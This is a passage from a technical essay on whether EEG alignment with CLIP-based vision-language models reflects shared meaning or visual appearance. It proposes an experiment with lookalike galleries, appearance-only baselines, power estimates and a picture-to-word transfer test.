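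This is a clear reason not to treat an EEG match as a sign of importance. But the evidence is limited, because Pinier and colleagues used one average signal from the front of the scalp and only 28 comparisons between kinds of sequence. Other attention heads may also have compensated for the ones removed.

The closest work on multimodal models uses fMRI. Zhang and colleagues found sparse features that predicted brain activity in three models that process video, sound and text. They set about 100 of these features to zero in each model, then compared the damage with the effect of removing equally active control features. In Qwen3-Omni, accuracy on the OmniBench benchmark fell from 61.3% to 51.7%, while removing the control features caused almost no loss. In the other two models, removing the brain-predicting features did about as much damage as removing the control features.

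Even in Qwen3-Omni, the effect was mostly limited to OmniBench, where the extra loss was 9.1 points. Over all five benchmarks together it was only 1.7 points, which implies about half a point on the other four. Features that predict brain activity can therefore matter to a model's performance, depending on the model and the task.

### From the image encoder to the assistant

All of these tests have to examine the same model that the EEG was matched to. This is harder when researchers fine-tune the image encoder towards the EEG. In ReTarget, the fine-tuning adds small trainable matrices to the encoder's weights and moves its output towards that of a fixed EEG encoder. *What Should EEG Be Aligned To?* reports accuracy before and after for five EEG encoders:

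| EEG encoder | Original image encoder | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGProject | 85.70% | 89.06% | 3.36 points |
| ATM-S | 80.15% | 87.70% | 7.55 points |
| TSConv | 72.45% | 82.20% | 9.75 points |
| EEGTransformer | 66.00% | 77.00% | 11.00 points |
| EEGNet | 47.00% | 65.25% | 18.25 points |

Fine-tuning helped more when the original accuracy was lower. Low scores leave more room for improvement, but the image encoder may also have adapted to the limitations of each EEG encoder. Fine-tuning produced five different image encoders, so the accuracies after fine-tuning don't describe the original encoder.

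*NeuroCLIP* (2025) also alters CLIP's embeddings, by training a small number of extra parameters while leaving CLIP's own weights unchanged. Probes and interventions might give different results on these adapted versions than on the original CLIP. To draw conclusions about the original, a study should report its score with the original and run its probes and interventions on it.

A larger gap is that typical EEG studies, such as *What Does the Brain See?* (2026), use only a CLIP image encoder, not the full assistant that people use. Two assistants that combined this encoder with different language models would get the same EEG score, even if one described the pictures correctly and the other described things that weren't there.

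EEG studies often use the image encoder's summary vector, while assistants usually pass its patch vectors to the language model, so the alignment score may not describe the language model's input. To learn about an assistant, researchers would have to compare EEG with activity after the projector and inside the language model, and check whether these layers match the EEG better than the image encoder alone does. To test the effect of removing information, they would have to remove it from the patch vectors the assistant uses and then examine the assistant's answers.

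Even a match with the whole model can miss important differences in behaviour. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the internal activity of seven multimodal models predicted fMRI data. The Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-Omni, which differ only in their post-training, had average correlations within 0.00002 of each other. Across the seven models, the match with the brain also had no clear relation to scores on three benchmarks, although the sample is too small to rule one out.

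## Designing an experiment that separates meaning from appearance

The usual test of an EEG encoder, which is to find the viewed picture among 200, can't show that a vision-language model and human viewers share object concepts, because it has only one picture of each kind of object. As *Brain-to-Image Generation* (2026) notes, the scores for finding the right picture and the right concept are then identical. A test for shared concepts needs several pictures of each concept, and incorrect options that look like the viewed picture but show something else.

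### The test set and its three scores

The test set has 40 concepts with five pictures each. Every participant sees all 200 pictures, and none of the 40 concepts appears in the training data. Using the same pictures in training and testing would be especially harmful. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) likens repeated responses to the same picture to noisy copies of an image. A classifier trained on some of the copies can sort the rest by features of that one picture. *Learning Exemplar Representations in Single-Trial EEG Category Decoding* (2024) tests for this with made-up categories that have no meaningful difference between them, so any above-chance accuracy must come from recognising individual pictures.

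The team also chooses the pictures so that the same 200 form 40 groups of five lookalikes, with five different concepts in each group. A strawberry on grass might share a group with a red ball on a lawn and a ladybird on a leaf. A sliced strawberry in a white bowl would belong to another group. The team then calculates three scores:

- **Exact picture:** the viewed picture ranks first among all 200. Chance is 0.5%.
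- **Same concept:** with the viewed picture removed, one of the other four pictures of its concept ranks first among the remaining 199. Chance is 4/199, or 2.0%.
- **Lookalikes:** the viewed picture ranks first among the five in its lookalike group. Chance is 20%.

If the lookalikes were perfectly matched, the scores should come out as follows:

| Score | Match rests on appearance | Match rests on meaning | Match rests on both |
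|---|---|---|---|
| Exact picture | At most 20% | At most 20% | Up to 100% |
| Same concept | 2% or lower | Up to 100% | Well above 2%, with some lookalikes ranked first instead |
| Lookalikes | About 20% | Up to 100% | Up to 100% |

Only appearance and meaning together single out one of the 200 pictures. A system that used appearance alone could narrow them to five lookalikes, and one that used meaning alone could narrow them to the five pictures of one concept, but either would then have to guess.

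### Matching the lookalikes

The team can describe each picture with Gabor filters, HOG and colour histograms, using the settings in *What Should EEG Be Aligned To?*. The team should compare pictures on each description separately, because an average would let a close match in colour hide a poor match in edges.

One possible rule is to count two pictures as lookalikes if their pair is among the most similar 10% on all three descriptions. If the descriptions were independent, one pair in 1,000 would pass. The THINGS-MEG experiment used 22,248 pictures, so each would have about 22 lookalikes. A 5% rule would leave about three, too few for a group of five.

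Even with the looser rule, the matching will be imperfect because all five pictures in a group have to resemble one another, so the team has to measure how well appearance alone performs on its test set. Hand-made features place lookalikes close together by design, so training the EEG encoder on them gives too weak a baseline for the same-concept score. An encoder trained on CLIP could still use appearance to find the right concept, for example by learning that red things tend to be fruit.

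A better baseline uses artificial recordings that contain only appearance:

1. Fit a regression that predicts the EEG from the hand-made features of the training pictures.
2. Use it to predict a response to every training and test picture.
3. Add realistic noise. For each picture, split the real recordings into two halves, average each half, subtract one average from the other and divide by two. This cancels the response and leaves about as much noise as the full average contains.
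4. Train the same EEG encoder on these recordings to match the same CLIP layer, and calculate all three scores.

The baseline accounts only for the features it includes. A stricter baseline would add features from an untrained image network, which respond to some shapes and arrangements that the three descriptions miss.

### People, pictures and trials

The fast pace of THINGS-EEG2 may favour appearance over meaning, so the team should show the pictures more slowly. At the pace of THINGS-MEG, about one picture every 1.5 seconds, the 82,160 trials of THINGS-EEG2 would take 34 hours per person instead of under five.

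The team can save time by showing each test picture only 20 times, which takes 4,000 trials, or 100 minutes. If the noise on one trial is 20 microvolts, as in the earlier example, averaging 20 showings reduces it to about 4.5 microvolts, compared with 2.2 after 80 showings. Training on 8,000 pictures shown twice each adds 16,000 trials, or six hours and 40 minutes. The team should also report the scores for averages of five and ten showings, to check whether averaging favours appearance over meaning.

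Showing images more slowly won't by itself make the match semantic. On THINGS-MEG, Xiao and colleagues reached 59.3% with AttrEcho, which adds measurements of appearance to CLIP's features, while Du and colleagues reached 48.0% by matching a middle layer of an image encoder. Measurements of appearance probably still help when people have more time to look, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

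The number of people to record depends on how much scores vary between participants. Gao and colleagues measured how often the top-ranked picture showed the right concept, using a larger gallery. Their ten participants scored between 9.0% and 22.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the standard error of a ten-person average is $4.8/\sqrt{10}$, or 1.5 points.

A different set of 40 concepts would also give a different result. Suppose the gain over the appearance baseline varies between concepts with a standard deviation of 20 points. (This is an assumption, which a pilot study should replace.) The combined standard error is approximately

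$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{4.8^2}{10}+\frac{20^2}{40}}\approx 3.5\text{ points}$$

Doubling the number of people would reduce this only to 3.3 points, but doubling the number of concepts would reduce it to 2.7, so adding concepts is the better use of spare recording time. With ten people and 40 concepts, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about ten points at the usual 5% significance level.

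The 2,000 answers (200 pictures for each of ten people) are not independent, because answers for the five pictures of a concept tend to be right or wrong together. *Brain-to-Image Generation* also warns that answers from a shared gallery depend on one another. Treating all the answers as independent would give a standard error of only 0.9 points for a score of 20%, which is far too small.

### What existing recordings can show

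The published result closest to the same-concept score comes from Gao and colleagues. They used existing EEG and added 11 more pictures of each of the 200 test objects to the gallery, making 2,400 in total. The top-ranked picture showed the right kind of object for 17.1% of responses, compared with 0.5% by chance. It was the viewed picture for 5.9% of responses and a different picture of the right kind of object for the other 11.2%. If they had removed the viewed picture, the score would have been between 11.2% and 17.1%.

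This is decent evidence that the match extends beyond a single photograph. But photographs of strawberries tend to look alike, and there was no appearance baseline.

Accuracy for the exact picture also fell oddly steeply, from 55.0% with 200 candidates to 5.9% with 2,400. NeuroBridge's accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 32.3% in Xiao and colleagues' gallery of 1,600 pictures. The branch that Gao and colleagues trained on an early CLIP layer dropped from 27.9% to 0.2%, although the normal-score model used earlier for gallery sizes predicts about 9%. The added pictures may have attracted matches for an unrelated reason, such as different cropping. In the 40-concept design, participants see every picture in the gallery, so experimenters can prepare them all the same way.

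A first version of the same-concept test needs no new recordings. The training part of THINGS-EEG2 has ten pictures of each concept, so researchers can leave 200 concepts out of training and use their 2,000 pictures as the test. With the viewed picture removed, nine of the remaining 1,999 show the same concept, so chance is 0.45%. ReTarget already trained systems without 200 of these concepts to choose their settings, but reported only how often the systems found the exact picture. Each picture was shown only four times, so the EEG is noisier, but using 200 concepts would reduce the combined standard error to about 2.1 points under the same assumptions.

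Two other datasets, THINGS-MEG and Alljoined-1.6M, would allow the same test. THINGS-MEG has 12 training pictures per concept. Alljoined-1.6M, which Xiao and colleagues also used, has recordings from 20 people who saw the THINGS-EEG2 pictures. Its 32-channel consumer equipment gives weaker results, with AttrEcho reaching 22.5% on the standard test.

With existing recordings, researchers can't choose pictures that form neat groups of lookalikes, but they can vary the share of lookalikes in the gallery. *Many Brains, One Geometry* (2026) did something similar with fMRI, using rivals from the same semantic cluster as the viewed picture. Its authors calculated the expected accuracy from the full ranking, without drawing any galleries at random. To use the method for appearance, let $N_a$ be the number of available lookalikes, $B_a$ the number that outrank the viewed picture and $n_a$ the number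 in the gallery. Let $N_o$, $B_o$ and $n_o$ be the same numbers for all other rivals. The viewed picture ranks first with probability

$$P=\frac{\binom{N_a-B_a}{n_a}}{\binom{N_a}{n_a}}\cdot\frac{\binom{N_o-B_o}{n_o}}{\binom{N_o}{n_o}}$$

where $\binom{N}{n}$ is the number of ways to choose $n$ items from $N$. Suppose two of 20 lookalikes and three of 179 other pictures outrank the viewed one. In a gallery with nine rivals, the viewed picture would rank first 86% of the time if none of them were lookalikes, but only 29% of the time if all of them were. A steep drop like this across many responses would suggest that the match depends heavily on appearance.

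### A worked result

The following results are invented. Ten people took part, and the standard error of each gain is 3.5 points.

| Score | Chance | Real recordings | Appearance-only recordings | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact picture | 0.5% | 48% | 41% | 7 points |
| Same concept | 2.0% | 21% | 9% | 12 points |
| Lookalikes | 20% | 66% | 60% | 6 points |

The 48% looks impressive, but the artificial recordings reach 41% without containing any information about meaning beyond what appearance gives away. They also reach 60% among lookalikes, so the matching was far from perfect. (The lookalike score can never be lower than the exact-picture score, because a picture that beats 199 rivals also beats the four in its group.)

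The same-concept score is the best evidence for the claim, with a gain of 12 points (95% confidence interval about 5 to 19). The recordings therefore help the system find other pictures of the same concept in a way that edges, texture and colour don't explain. For lookalikes, the interval is about −1 to 13, so that result is compatible with no gain.

The team then runs two more checks, whose results are also hypothetical. When it trains the encoder to match DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, the same-concept score is 20%, so the result gives no reason to credit CLIP's training on language. When it trains the encoder on recordings from nine people and tests it on the tenth, the same-concept score is 5%, compared with 4% for the appearance-only recordings.

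The team can conclude that, within one person, EEG and CLIP agree about which pictures show the same kind of object more than simple appearance can explain. It can't conclude that the model shares concepts with human viewers in general, because the gain nearly disappears in new people. Differences in anatomy could explain the loss, but the broader claim would still lack support. If the same-concept score had been 10% instead of 21%, the team couldn't have drawn even the narrower conclusion, despite the 48% result.

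### From pictures to words

Participants in all of these tests look at pictures, so shape or some other visual property that the baseline misses could still explain a gain. A stronger test trains the encoder on responses to pictures and then gives it responses to written or spoken words, because the word "strawberry" shares neither the fruit's color nor its shape.

The team would average CLIP's embeddings of the five pictures of each concept, then check whether the EEG for a word matches the right one of the 40 averages, where chance is 2.5%. Participants should do the word session first, so that they can't recall the photographs. Matching EEG to a model's text embeddings can't replace the word session, because the EEG may still come from people looking at pictures, as it did when Gao and colleagues' system picked the right object name among 200 for 10.35% of responses.

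MEG studies provide good evidence that brain responses to pictures and words have something in common. In *Spatiotemporal Properties of Common Semantic Categories for Words and Pictures*, classifiers trained on responses to pictures could identify the category of words between 225 and 430 milliseconds after the words appeared. Classifiers trained on responses to words could do the same for pictures between 150 and 430 milliseconds. In *Temporal dynamics of access to amodal representations of category-level conceptual information*, Leonardelli, Fait and Fairhall (2019) found shared patterns for people and places, which appeared about 90 milliseconds later for words than for pictures.

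The fMRI results support the same conclusion. The review *Multivariate cross-classification* describes a study in which classifiers transferred between words and pictures of tools and dwellings in both directions, even across people. *Decoding semantics across fMRI sessions with different stimulus modalities* reports significant transfer between spoken and written words, but with a clear loss of accuracy. All of these studies used a few broad categories, so telling 40 concepts apart would be much harder.

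People's judgements also suggest that vision and language share a structure. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs, and separately their captions, by similarity. The average arrangements had a correlation of 0.781, although the correlation between individuals' arrangements averaged only 0.161.

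EEG responses to words are harder to decode than responses to pictures. *Identifying Object Categories from Event-Related EEG* (Simanova, van Gerven and colleagues, 2010) classified 89% of trials correctly when people saw drawings. Accuracy was lower for spoken and written names, and significant in only some people. *Decoding Semantics from Dynamic Brain Activation Patterns* (Magnabosco and Hauk, 2024) combined EEG and MEG and could decode the category of written words only in temporal and frontal regions, between 250 and 500 milliseconds. A transfer test therefore needs electrodes over the whole head and has to allow for a delay. If the team tries several delays, it should repeat the search on shuffled data.

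In *EEG-based classification models reveal differential neural processing of words and images*, 30 participants saw both pictures and words from five categories, so those recordings might allow a first transfer test. Nobody appears to have published such a test for an EEG encoder aligned with a vision-language model.

#### Word form and word meaning

Decoding words from EEG doesn't necessarily involve their meaning. Ling, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *How are visual words represented?*, decoded written words from EEG. According to Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, the 80 words in that study were easiest to tell apart at about 170 milliseconds. How easily two words could be told apart depended on how similar they were in appearance and spelling, but not in meaning.

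Other studies have found signs of meaning in EEG. In *Traces of Meaning Itself*, EEG recorded during reading predicted several components of word vectors, which represent a word's meaning by the words that appear near it in text. These vectors also correlate with word frequency, and frequent words tend to be short, so word length could contribute to the predictions. *Using EEG to decode semantics during an artificial language learning task* avoided this problem by teaching people arbitrary symbols for words, so the symbols' shapes gave no clue to meaning. However, participants may have recalled the sound of each word.

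Marquardt and colleagues made the most thorough recent attempt to control for word form. One person read Sherlock Holmes stories word by word for about 49 hours, while 19 electrodes recorded EEG across some 240,000 word presentations. Each word appeared in a random colour, size and letter spacing, and in one of 37 fonts. The researchers trained an EEG encoder to match each word's representation in the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

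In the version without context, the right word ranked in the top ten of 512 presentations 7.9 percentage points more often than after shuffling. Adding context raised the difference to 19.8 points, but 5.9 of those came from recognising the passage rather than the word. When Marquardt and colleagues removed four electrodes over visual areas, their main measure of word decoding fell by about a third.

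The researchers don't consider any of these controls decisive. Changing the font doesn't change the letters, and signals from the visual cortex also reach other electrodes. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best versions and scored them on the same data. They plan to test whether an encoder trained on reading also works when people listen.

Word form is much less of a problem for transfer from pictures to words, because an encoder trained only on photographs of objects has had little chance to learn how the brain responds to letters. But the transfer could still depend on sound or appearance instead of meaning. People may silently name the pictures, and the encoder could be using the sound of the name. They may also imagine a red fruit when they read "strawberry". The team can check whether wrong answers tend to resemble the right one in name or appearance.

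A failed transfer would be hard to interpret on its own, so the team should also train an encoder on EEG responses to words and test it on new presentations of words. If that encoder can't identify the concepts either, the recordings probably contain too little information about the words for the transfer test to be informative.
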